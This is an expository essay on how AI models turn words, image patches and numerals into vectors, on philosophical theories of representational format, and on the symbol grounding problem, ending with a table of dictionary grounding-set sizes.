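# Representation formats in AI systems and whether they support grounded concepts

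## How neural networks turn words, images and numbers into vectors

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its output by passing lists of numbers, called vectors, through many layers of arithmetic. The network learns the constants in that arithmetic from examples instead of having a programmer set them. In the systems behind today's chatbots and image-reading assistants, the network first turns every word, image patch and digit into a vector. Researchers in computer science, cognitive science and philosophy treat these vectors as representations, meaning internal states that stand for something else and guide what the system does. They disagree about what the vectors stand for and whether a system that runs on them has concepts, which are reusable representations of kinds, properties and relations that can combine with others in thought or inference.

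A model can receive a rectangle as the word "rectangle", as a picture, or as a list of corner coordinates such as (0, 0), (120, 0), (120, 45), (0, 45). These inputs carry somewhat different information. The word applies to every rectangle, whatever its size. The picture fixes the proportions, but also includes a colour and a line thickness that are irrelevant to being a rectangle. The list gives the exact size, from which the area can be calculated, but does not name the shape. To represent what all three have in common, a model would need an internal state that each input produces, that a slanted parallelogram does not produce, and that the model uses to answer questions such as whether the diagonals are equal. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a state exists, and where it could arise depends on how each input enters the network.

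### Text

A language model starts by cutting text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. A fixed vocabulary lists the possible tokens. Google's open model family Gemma 4 has about 262,000, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Each token's number in that list identifies one row of a large table. This row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and gave each token an embedding of 512 numbers. The lookup ignores spelling and meaning, and before training, the row for "rectangle" is no more related to the row for "square" than to the row for "Tuesday".

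After training it does, and a little geometry makes this measurable. Suppose that embeddings had two numbers instead of hundreds, and that training had produced these (the values are invented):

rectangle = (4, 3)  square = (3, 4)  Tuesday = (−3, 4)

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For "rectangle" and "square" it is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24; for "rectangle" and "Tuesday" it is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0. The dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths, so researchers often divide it by both lengths to get the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each vector above has length 5, so the cosine similarity of "rectangle" and "square" is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of "rectangle" and "Tuesday" is 0. Doubling "rectangle" to (8, 6) would double its dot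 product with "square" but leave their cosine similarity at 0.96.

A direction in vector space is a vector of length 1, and its dot product with another vector gives the distance that the other vector extends along it. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), "rectangle" scores 5, "square" 4.8 and "Tuesday" 0, so one might guess that this direction has to do with shape. An experimenter can also delete the direction by subtracting from each vector the part that lies along it. This changes "square" to (−0.84, 1.12), which scores 0, and leaves "Tuesday" unchanged. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that deleting one direction from the internal vectors of models trained with images damaged their performance on navigation problems posed purely in text, but not on logic problems.

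A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so it contains no information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a second vector to each embedding. Its values come from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths and depend only on the token's position. The sums then pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

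Hidden states take in context through attention. At each layer, learned matrices turn every token's hidden state into three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the other token's value flows in. For all tokens at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. In "The rectangle is wider than it is tall", suppose that at the word "it" the scaled score for "rectangle" is 2 and the score for "wider" is 0, and ignore the other words. Softmax gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and the hidden state for "it" receives a mixture made mostly of the value from "rectangle".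 The original transformer ran eight such operations side by side in each attention step. A small network then processes each position separately, and every step adds its output to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it.

In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state for "rectangle" can therefore reflect a preceding "red" but not a following "of grass".

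The network uses the final hidden state at each position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the network's constants to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast these vectors with the symbols of older AI programs, whose shapes were arbitrary, because the statistics of the text determine the position of a word's vector. But the procedure tests only predictions about text, so any information about rectangles in the vectors is there because it helps to predict words.

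### Images

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three colour values each, and it has no natural units like the words in a text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) divides the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels yields N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. Each patch is a list of 16×16×3 = 768 numbers. The same learned matrix maps each list to a vector of the length the network uses. The network then adds a position vector to each one, and a transformer processes the resulting vectors as it would process word vectors. A network that turns an image into vectors in this way is called a vision encoder.

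Image patches differ from words in two ways. A word's embedding comes from a table with a limited number of rows, whereas a patch's vector varies continuously with the pixels, so a slightly darker edge gives a slightly different vector. The position vectors also do not encode the image's two-dimensional layout at the start of training. In the 196-patch example, the fifteenth patch lies directly below the first, but the network must learn this and all other spatial relations between patches from examples. The sides of a large rectangle run through dozens of patches, and the network can establish that two sides are parallel only through attention among those patches.

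Earlier vision networks had neighbourhood relations built into every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformer scored a few percentage points below these networks when both trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on 14 to 300 million. At least for classifying pictures, a large amount of data made up for the spatial structure missing from its design.

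### Numerals

The network receives the list of corners as text, and the tokeniser splits numerals as it splits everything else, though where it splits them varies between models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that early Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) groups Gemma and Mistral with the single-digit models, and GPT-2 and DeepSeek-R1 with the multi-digit ones. So the width of the rectangle, 120, becomes three vectors in Gemma and one in Llama 3. In Llama 3 that vector is an ordinary row in the table, and only training can bring it close to the row for 121.

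*IGC* (2025) explains that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, splitting 1234 into "123" and "4", and 12345 into "123" and "45". The token "123" is therefore worth 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the hidden state over "123" can't reflect how many digits follow. This grouping hurts arithmetic performance. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better results, and earlier work by Singh and Strouse in which grouping from the right also helped.

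### From a vision encoder into a language model

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, describes such a model as a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that lets the language model draw on the encoder's output. In most current systems that mechanism is a small network, the projector, as *LRCP* (2026) observes. *LatentLens* (2026) sets out the usual recipe: the projector maps each vector from the encoder to a vector of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The results then stand in the input sequence beside the words of the question. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement as

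p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer; E is the encoder, P the projector, emb the table of word embeddings and f the language model. The semicolon joins two sequences end to end. From the first layer on, the language model applies the same operations to vectors that came from pixels and vectors that came from words. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL places the patch vectors in the context as it would any other token's embedding.

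Its successor, Qwen3-VL, uses a two-layer projector to merge each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen's engineers followed the typical order of training. They first trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, with the encoder and the language model frozen, and then trained all the parts together on about a trillion more tokens. They also added features from three depths of the encoder directly to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers, so image information enters the language model at these layers as well as at the input.

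Lee and colleagues at Baseten tested how much a projector can do when the language model never changes. They trained a projector of 50 million parameters (adjustable constants) between a frozen encoder of about 400 million and a frozen text-only language model of 743 billion. The combined system answered 56.8% of questions correctly on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic disciplines, compared with 42.3% without the images. It gained less than two points on tasks that require comparing several images, and its training had included only single images. The main runs used one random seed and one family of encoders, so the exact figures are provisional.

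In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the average image-token vector and the average text-token vector. It was only 0.02 where the image vectors enter the language model, but rose to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, near the final layer. On average, then, the projector's output is nearly orthogonal to the text vectors, so "translation" describes its work only loosely. The two averages become similar only inside the language model. However, anything that all late hidden states share would raise this similarity, so a value of 0.91 does not establish that a patch showing a rectangle ends up near the word "rectangle".

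A separate encoder is not essential either. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google DeepMind replaced a 550-million-parameter encoder with a single 35-million-parameter matrix that maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the early and middle layers of the language model then behave like an implicit encoder. Corrupting the hidden states of image patches disrupted the output up to about layer 22. In another model, Chameleon, the output's dependence on these states began to fade between layers 8 and 11. These interventions show that the states are necessary up to those depths, but they do not identify a specific layer where the encoding takes place.

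Other designs treat images more like text. The models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) add a fixed list of discrete image codes to the text vocabulary and convert each picture into codes from that list. A 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 32 by 32 grid of codes, or 1,024 tokens, plus markers at the ends of the rows. The converter learned its codes only by reconstructing pixels. The encoder in Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, first learned by matching images with their captions, so language had shaped its visual vectors before they reached a language model.

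### Input format and internal format

Words, image patches and digits all become vectors of the same length, which the same layers process. The form in which information arrives (the input format) can therefore differ from the form in which the model holds it (the internal format). For example, a network could receive corner coordinates as a string of characters but hold them as something like positions on a plane. It could also receive a picture as a grid, but its later layers may retain little more than a verbal label. The kind of internal format depends on which operations can act on it, a question that theories of format address, so knowing only that a representation is a vector is not enough to identify its format.

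*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that language models place inputs with similar meanings near one another, whatever their form, and offers some evidence for this. When Llama 3 processes Chinese text, arithmetic expressions or code, its hidden states are often closest to English tokens with the same meaning, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, behaves similarly with images. Interventions phrased in English can also steer how a model handles input that is not English. These results are good evidence that representations of different inputs overlap, but weaker evidence that the model keeps all the information in an image, because a hidden state can be closest to "rectangle" and still have lost the rectangle's proportions.

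Behavioural tests suggest less unity across formats. One benchmark, IsoBench, pairs a function's formula with its graph, or a network's table of connections with a drawing of it. Such pairs need care to make equivalent. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that when a drawing uses colour to mark the start and end of a flow, the wording of the task has to identify them for the table version. In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) built equivalent pairs in four domains that have both a standard written notation and a standard visual one, and tested 21 vision-language models on them. Accuracy was often lower with the image than with the notation, and a model's answers to the two versions agreed relatively rarely. Tang and colleagues attribute many of the errors to notation that the tokeniser split badly and images that the model misperceived. The models could still have a shared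 internal representation that these faulty inputs never reached, but the results show that words and images don't necessarily share content just because both are encoded as vectors.

According to Vo's textbook, photographs, captions and sounds share content because they are projections of one underlying state of the world, and a vision-language model learns a hidden representation of that state. The claim about the data is plausible, since a photograph and its caption often have a common cause, but it does not follow that vectors computed from them stand for that cause. Philosophers call the problem of how a system's internal states could mean anything apart from our interpretation of them the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise it again for vectors, and argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve it.

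In the systems above, the form of a representation is separate from the origin of its data. Apertus 1.5 holds visual data as codes from a finite list, much like words, and a text tokeniser can encode exact spatial information given as a list of corners. This leaves open what determines whether the vectors mean anything, their format or the source of the data that shaped them.

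## What a representational format is

A mercury thermometer and a digital one on the same wall both read 23 °C. The two readings have the same content, the temperature of the room, but different vehicles. One is a column of liquid and the other is a pattern of lit segments. The vehicles also represent temperature in different ways, which philosophers call a difference in format. As the room warms, the column gets taller, whereas the digital display changes from "23" to "24", a different pattern of the same height.

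In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) count a physical property of an object as part of the vehicle only if the system using the representation is sensitive to it. In a paper map, the relevant properties are the printed shapes and colours, whatever the type of paper. In a digital computer, they are two ranges of voltage, one for 0 and one for 1, and the exact voltage within a range makes no difference. In an artificial neural network, the vehicles are numbers, whichever chip stores them.

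Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think that cognitive science needs the notion of format to explain which transformations a system can carry out on its representations, and why some representations make a task quicker or easier than others do. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon argued for the importance of this kind of efficiency in a 1987 paper on diagrams. They called two representations informationally equivalent if each supports the same inferences, and computationally equivalent if the inferences that are quick and easy from one are also quick and easy from the other. A diagram and a list of sentences can contain the same facts, but the diagram puts facts about neighbouring things side by side, which saves a search through the list.

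A rectangle shows the same thing on a small scale. We can describe one by its corners, (0, 0), (120, 0), (120, 45) and (0, 45), or by its centre (60, 22.5), width 120, height 45 and tilt 0°. Either description can be calculated from the other, so for rectangles the two are informationally equivalent. They differ in how much calculation a given question requires. Finding the area takes one multiplication from the width and height, but the corner list requires some subtraction first. The corner list shows directly whether (120, 45) is a corner, while the other description requires a calculation.

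### Formats modelled on words and pictures

Most theories of format start from representations that people make for one another. A language-like format has discrete symbols that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. An iconic format resembles a picture. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Formats of Cognitive Representation*, explain the difference with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's principle that every part of a picture of X is a picture of some part of X. However you cut a drawing of a rectangle, each piece that contains some of the outline shows some of the rectangle. But the sentence "the rectangle is wide" has meaningful parts only where grammar allows them, so the fragment "angle is w" stands for nothing.

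Two other terms, analogue format and structural representation, are defined without comparison to words or pictures. In an analogue format, some magnitude of the vehicle rises or falls with the magnitude it represents, as the height of the mercury does with temperature. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines a structural representation as one in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things they stand for. On a map, for example, the distance between two dots represents the distance between two towns.

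From the 1970s on, psychologists argued about which format people use when they picture something in their minds. Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images are depictive, with parts laid out somewhat as in a picture. Zenon Pylyshyn held that a single, sentence-like format underlies all thought, including imagery. In one of Kosslyn's experiments, people memorised a map, then pictured it and moved their attention from one place to another. They took longer when the places were farther apart, as one would expect if attention had to cross a picture-like space. Pylyshyn replied that people might simply be reproducing what they know about looking at real maps. The timings alone can't decide the matter, because behaviour depends on both the format and the process that operates on it. A process that worked one by one through a list of sentences about neighbouring places would also take longer for longer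 routes.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think comparing internal representations to words and pictures has misled researchers. A sentence or a map gets its content from people's intentions and conventions, and it has a reader who understands it. A brain area or a network layer has no such reader, only further mechanisms that respond to its state. Theorists also use internal representations to explain how people can interpret sentences and maps, so an account of internal formats that relied on interpretation would be circular. The comparison also tends to lead researchers to consider very few formats. For example, when Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that systematic thought requires a language-like format, they gave little weight to formats that resemble neither sentences nor pictures.

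### Content, vehicle or mapping

Theories also differ over which aspect of a representation determines its format. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani divide them into three families, according to whether they base format on content, the vehicle, or the mapping between the two.

John Haugeland distinguished three representational formats by their contents. Logical representations have contents that are independent of other elements. Iconic representations have contents tied to one another by their relations, as the points of a shape are. Distributed representations have contents linked by similarity or by patterns of stimulus and response. The classification is useful for asking what a system represents, but it has difficulty with the two thermometers, which represent the same temperature in what seem to be different formats. A defender could reply that the mercury column also represents "warmer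 than" and the digits do not, but without independent evidence about the contents, this reply would only restate the difference in format.

More theorists classify formats by their vehicles. On a simple version of this view, a format is discrete if its vehicles come in separate types, such as digits, and analogue if they vary continuously. The second hand of a watch is a problem for this version because it may tick in steps, yet its angle still grows with the elapsed seconds. Maley (2026) therefore counts it as analogue in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*. The same applies to neural networks, whose numbers have limited precision and so, strictly speaking, vary in steps.

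The remaining family defines formats by the mapping between vehicles and contents. In *The Structure of Analog Representation* (2023), Lee, Myers and Rabin argue that a system is analogue if its rules of interpretation map structural features of the vehicles onto structural features of the contents, and that systems can be more or less analogue. One of Maley's examples shows why the mapping matters. Suppose a thermometer represented 0 °C by a column 12 cm high, 1 °C by one of 44 cm and 2 °C by one of 5 cm. It would have the same sort of vehicles and contents as an ordinary thermometer, but a taller column would no longer mean a higher temperature, so the representation would not be analogue.

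We know how a thermometer's states map to temperatures because the maker printed a scale on it. A network's hidden states have no such scale, so researchers have to work out what they stand for, partly from what the rest of the network does with them. An account of format that starts from the operations performed on these states would therefore help.

### Formats as available transformations

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani offer a vehicle-based account that counts only the computational properties of vehicles. They propose that a format is a computational profile, which consists of two sorts of constraint. Inner constraints limit the values a vehicle can take along each of its dimensions. Outer constraints limit the values a vehicle can take given the values of another vehicle. Together, these constraints determine which transformations are available.

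The two descriptions of the rectangle have different profiles in this sense. In the corner list, all eight numbers can change independently, so moving one corner leaves the others in place and usually produces a shape that is no longer a rectangle. In the description by centre, size and tilt, changing the width from 120 to 130 shifts all four corners at once, and every setting of the numbers gives a rectangle. A system that used this format would never have to check whether the diagonals were equal, but it could not represent a slanted parallelogram.

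Elisabeth Camp's work on baboons, which Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss at length, provides a test with real animals. Female baboons live in a hierarchy with two levels. Families are ranked, and within a family a younger mature sister usually ranks above an older one. The females act according to these ranks in their own disputes and their relatives'. They also seem surprised when experimenters play calls in which a low-ranking female challenges a high-ranking one. Researchers can therefore describe something of the content (who dominates whom) and the vehicle (some feature of neural activity), but this does not yet explain how the animals keep track of changes in the hierarchy.

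Suppose a troop has four families of six females each, which makes 276 pairs. If a baboon stored a sentence-like record for every pair, two families trading places in the order would require changes to 36 records. In a tree diagram, with families as branches and females as twigs, swapping two branches changes all 36 relations in one step. Camp proposes that the baboons' format is something like this tree. Her proposal also explains why baboons' behaviour elsewhere gives little sign of a language-like format, which would be powerful enough for many other tasks.

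This is a good argument against a long list of pairwise records, but it doesn't show that baboons use a tree. A baboon could also store one number for each family's rank and another for each female's rank within her family, and compare the family numbers first. That would handle the swap almost as efficiently. If the numbers were analogue magnitudes, we might expect baboons to confuse neighbouring ranks more than distant ones, which we would not expect if they used a tree. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani regard Camp's diagram as a heuristic, a first sketch of a profile to be corrected by later evidence.

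They apply the account more directly to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Researchers often describe these cells as a map, although cells for neighbouring places do not lie next to one another in the hippocampus. Nearness corresponds instead to a tendency to fire together, with activity in one cell making activity in the cells for nearby places more likely. The profile is thus a set of vehicles that constrain one another's values probabilistically. Nothing in it is specific to space, and there is evidence that the same system also handles "distances" between abstract concepts.

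Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani adapt two other properties from Nelson Goodman, density and repleteness, which can be used to compare formats that resemble no familiar kind of representation. A format is dense to the extent that there are further vehicles between any two, and a vehicle is replete to the extent that it varies along many dimensions that matter to the computation. On their analysis, remembering an event may involve converting rich perceptual detail into a sparser format that keeps only the gist, then filling in the rest at recall. A vision-language model that kept only a verbal label for a picture would make a similar change, because the new format can't represent the picture's proportions.

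On this account, the thermometer with scrambled heights has the same format as the ordinary one because both have the same possible values, though that format suits the task badly in the scrambled case. Not everyone will accept this. Someone who thinks that "analogue" names a format will want format to depend on the mapping again, which requires a precise definition of a mapping that preserves structure.

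### Homomorphism and isomorphism

A homomorphism is a function from one set to another that preserves a relation among the members. Take the relation "at most as large as", written ≤. A function f from temperatures to column heights is a homomorphism if, for any temperatures a and b,

a ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(b).

A thermometer that moves only in whole centimetres and rounds down might show 20.0 °C and 20.4 °C as 20 cm, and 21.0 °C as 21 cm. The heights never reverse the order of the temperatures, so the mapping f from temperature to height is a homomorphism for the relation ≤. It is not a homomorphism for <, because 20.0 is less than 20.4 but the two heights are equal. An isomorphism would also have to pair each temperature with exactly one height, and each height with exactly one temperature, and preserve the relation in both directions. f is not an isomorphism because 20.0 °C and 20.4 °C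 share a height.

Maley argues that analogue representation requires only a homomorphism. A thermometer with 101 possible heights represents a range containing far more than 101 temperatures, so no isomorphism exists. The smallest difference the thermometer can show is its resolution. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, had defined analogue and structural representation by partial isomorphism and now agrees that homomorphism is better, but for a different reason. Mallory's function maps vehicles to contents, the opposite direction from Maley's. Without the one-to-one requirement, two different vehicles can have the same content, as synonyms do.

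The requirement that a mapping preserve some relation is too weak. Even the scrambled thermometer would meet it, because one could invent a relation that puts 12 cm before 44 cm and 44 cm before 5 cm. Maley therefore requires the mapping to preserve the order that magnitudes already have, such as from shorter to taller or from colder to warmer.

Maley then extends the definition to several dimensions. The height of the mercury varies with temperature over time. In a greyscale photograph, the grey level at each point varies with the light at the corresponding point of the scene, across two spatial dimensions instead of time. The photograph preserves the order of the light levels and the layout of the points. Since theorists of structural representation describe maps in much the same way, Maley concludes that "structural" and "analogue" are two names for one kind of representation.

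One of Maley's examples of something that is not an analogue representation is a grocery conveyor belt that stops when an object breaks a beam of light. The beam is either broken or not, and there is no underlying magnitude that a finer detector could show. A sensor that stops the belt when an object comes within a certain distance can give the same yes-or-no signal, but Maley counts it as an analogue representation of very low resolution because a designer could refine it to show several distances.

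His treatment of place cells is less convincing. He describes their spatial arrangement as preserving the layout of the environment, but Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani point out that neighbouring cells do not represent neighbouring places. The example still works if the preserved relation is the cells' tendency to fire together. But that relation has its effects through the connections between cells, and Maley and Mallory disagree about whether such connections belong to the representation.

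### Nominal codes, directions and distances in a transformer

Mallory argues that transformer language models contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Some contents lie in the network's weights, the constants set during training, and others in its activation vectors. Sprevak and Fallon add in *Intro to the Symposium* that, on Mallory's view, no single component, whether a neuron, a pattern of activation or a region of activation space, is the vehicle in every case.

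Some codes in the system are nominal, meaning that no relation among the vehicles matches a relation among their contents. Mallory gives some methods of tokenisation as an example. If an engineer renumbered the whole vocabulary and rearranged the rows of the embedding table to match, the model's output would stay the same, so the closeness of two tokens' numbers represents nothing. The discrete image codes in some recent models are also nominal, although they come from pictures. A vision encoder's patch vectors are not nominal, because they vary continuously with the pixels.

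Other contents are features that the model encodes as directions. A direction usually involves many neurons, so no single neuron has to represent the feature. The model uses a direction when it multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix, which takes the dot product of the hidden state with each row of the matrix. For example, a row with the weights (0.8, 0.6) gives high scores to the invented embeddings of "rectangle" and "square" and a score of 0 to "Tuesday". Later layers can respond to the size of the score or only to whether it is high or low.

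Mallory's third case concerns the distances between vectors, which attention can exploit through its dot product of query and key. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the dot product as a measure of similarity, and its connection with distance is exact:

|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2 q·k

If the lengths of the query q and the key k stay the same, a larger dot product means a smaller distance between them. But learned matrices produce the queries and keys from hidden states, so attention is sensitive only to the relations that these matrices preserve.

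Suppose that the embeddings are rectangle = (4, 3), square = (3, 4) and Tuesday = (−3, 4), and that one attention head, one of the operations that run side by side, has matrices that keep only the first number of each vector. The score between "rectangle" and "square" is then 4×3 = 12, and the score between "rectangle" and "Tuesday" is 4×(−3) = −12. A second head keeps only the second number, so both scores are 3×4 = 12. "Square" and "Tuesday" are six units apart in the space, but only the first head's scores for "rectangle" reflect that distance. Real heads also seem to specialise. *From Tokens To Agents* cites research in which some heads consistently attended to adjacent positions while others tracked the agreement between a subject and its verb.

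Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, an older design that processes a text one token at a time and keeps a single running summary. In its plain form the update is

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

where xₜ is the embedding of the current token, hₜ₋₁ the previous summary, W and U are fixed matrices, and tanh squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. The network multiplies each embedding by fixed weights, but it never multiplies one embedding by another. It may have received the same vectors for "rectangle" and "square" as a transformer, and the distance between them may be the same, but no operation computes that distance. In Mallory's terms, attention heads make a transformer more expressive because they give it access to content that was only implicit in the relations among its vectors.

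The contrast holds for the built-in operations, but is perhaps less sharp for what a trained network does. A large enough recurrent network could learn to approximate a comparison between the current token and its summary of earlier ones. Similar embeddings also push the summary in similar directions, so what the network learns about squares can carry over to rectangles without any explicit comparison. Mallory could answer that this transfer is a benefit of analogue organisation, which also limits the damage from noise, and that such a benefit is different from computing on the relation itself.

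Mallory uses the same distinction to argue against Maley's thesis. A system of vehicles can have an analogue structure that no operation acts on. For Mallory, this structure becomes structural representation only when the relations between vehicles are used in computing the relations between their contents. Adding dimensions, as Maley does in moving from thermometers to photographs, is therefore not enough for structural representation. The number of dimensions a vehicle can vary along is a property of the medium, while the format depends on which of these dimensions the operations are sensitive to.

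Maley would keep the operations out of the definition. He argues that a photograph is a structural representation but not a mechanism. An anemometer and the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer from the Second World War, both represent wind speed in an analogue way, although the first does almost nothing with it and the second feeds it through thousands of moving parts. But he also accepts that a structure-preserving mapping is not enough to make something a representation, and that in systems such as language models researchers have to look at the structure's downstream effects. So neither philosopher has to call a neat arrangement of vectors a structural representation if nothing in the network uses it. They disagree about a narrower case, in which a network uses each vector separately without comparing them.

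Part of this disagreement is about what a word means. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* cites an older definition by Randy Gallistel, on which the relations among vehicles must correspond to relations in the world but need not carry content themselves. Maley's usage is natural under that definition. But Mallory's stricter usage has a practical advantage for neural networks, because only the network's own operations use its vectors, and no viewer compares them the way one can compare the parts of a photograph.

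*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who prompted three language models with colour terms and compared the resulting activations with a three-dimensional space of perceived colour. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, which makes the activations a candidate for analogue representation of colour. In Mallory's stricter usage, they would count as structural only if the models also used the closeness of "red" to "orange" to compute something about the colours.

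*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) suggests why such arrangements might be useful. It reports that language models hold relations between concepts in the arrangement of their representations, rather than in a separate direction for each relation. In Google's Gemma and two larger models, for instance, the arrangement of words about water partly matched that of numerical temperatures. The proposed explanation is that a model can use a simple map to compare two domains that have the same internal organisation. Like Larkin and Simon's argument, this explanation concerns how much computation a representation requires. It remains a hypothesis, because matching arrangements do not establish that a model makes the comparison.

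Colin Klein is more sceptical about how rich these formats can be. *What do Language Models Model?* (Klein 2025) argues from the transformer's architecture that it supports linear formats at best, whereas human language relies on formats with more structure. This doesn't contradict Mallory's claim, because a model could have several formats that are all fairly simple. A simple format can also represent complex content. For example, a list of sentences can describe a family tree, although the list has no branches. Klein's position, as Sprevak and Fallon summarise it, allows that language models represent complex causal and linguistic structures.

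Whether "vector" names a format depends on how finely one divides formats, and Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani allow for both coarse and fine divisions. At the coarsest level, the hidden states at one layer of a transformer share a format because they have the same number of entries and the same weights act on all of them. This distinguishes them from a tree of symbols, but it explains little about what the model can do with a rectangle. One direction in a hidden state might indicate whether the shape is a rectangle, another might vary with its width, and an attention head might compare the whole state with that of a second rectangle. These are different formats in the same list of numbers. "Vector" is therefore better understood as the name of a medium, and to identify the formats in it, one has to know which differences among the numbers affect which of the network's operations.

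## What grounding means, and whether relations among words can supply it

The operations that act on a vector determine what kind of representation it can be, but not what it represents, if anything. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) raised this question in *The symbol grounding problem* about AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He asked how the symbols' meaning could be intrinsic to such a system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

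Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. You look up a word and find a string of characters, then look those up and find more. You could memorise which characters appear in every definition without learning that one of the words means "horse". Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this as a merry-go-round of symbols. A symbolic program seems to have the same problem because its rules operate only on the shapes of symbols, which are arbitrary.

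The dictionary example resembles an older thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to compose fluent answers to questions in Chinese. The person understands none of it, so Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Searle asks about understanding, which he leaves unexplained, while Harnad asks whether a system's symbols mean anything, which they might even if the system understands nothing. They add that Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks too, whereas Harnad's applies only to symbolic programs.

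They disagree about the remedy too. For Searle, cameras and microphones would only bring more uninterpreted symbols into the room, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to the senses through two kinds of non-symbolic representation, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains. Iconic representations are analogue copies of the patterns that objects project onto the senses, and they let a system judge how much two inputs differ. Categorical representations keep only the features that identify a category. Together they give meaning to a basic set of names, and other names get their meaning from definitions built from that set. A system that could recognise rectangles and equal lengths could then learn "square" from the words "rectangle with equal sides", without having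 seen a square.

### How many words need grounding

If definitions can supply the meanings of most words, how large must the basic set be? *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) turned this into a problem about graphs. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, worked it out for four English dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014). They drew an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it. A grounding set is a set of words that lets a reader who knows them learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order. It must contain at least one word from every circle of definitions.

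A five-word dictionary might define "large" and "small" in terms of each other, "person" and "human" in terms of each other, and "giant" in terms of "large" and "person". A reader who already knows one word from each circular pair, such as "large" and "person", can learn the rest from the definitions, but no single word is enough. "Giant" can be removed from the dictionary without affecting the other entries because no other definition uses it.

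Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues repeatedly removed words like "giant" until no such words remained, and called the rest the Kernel. Most of the Kernel is the Core, a group of words in which following definitions leads from any word to any other. The Core's definitions rarely or never use words from outside it. The remaining Kernel words, the Satellites, form small clusters around the Core. The Core alone cannot define the whole dictionary because the Satellites contain their own circular definitions.

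| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Core | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 2,009 (8%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 1,786 (6%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 6,392 (8%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 7,977 (9%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |

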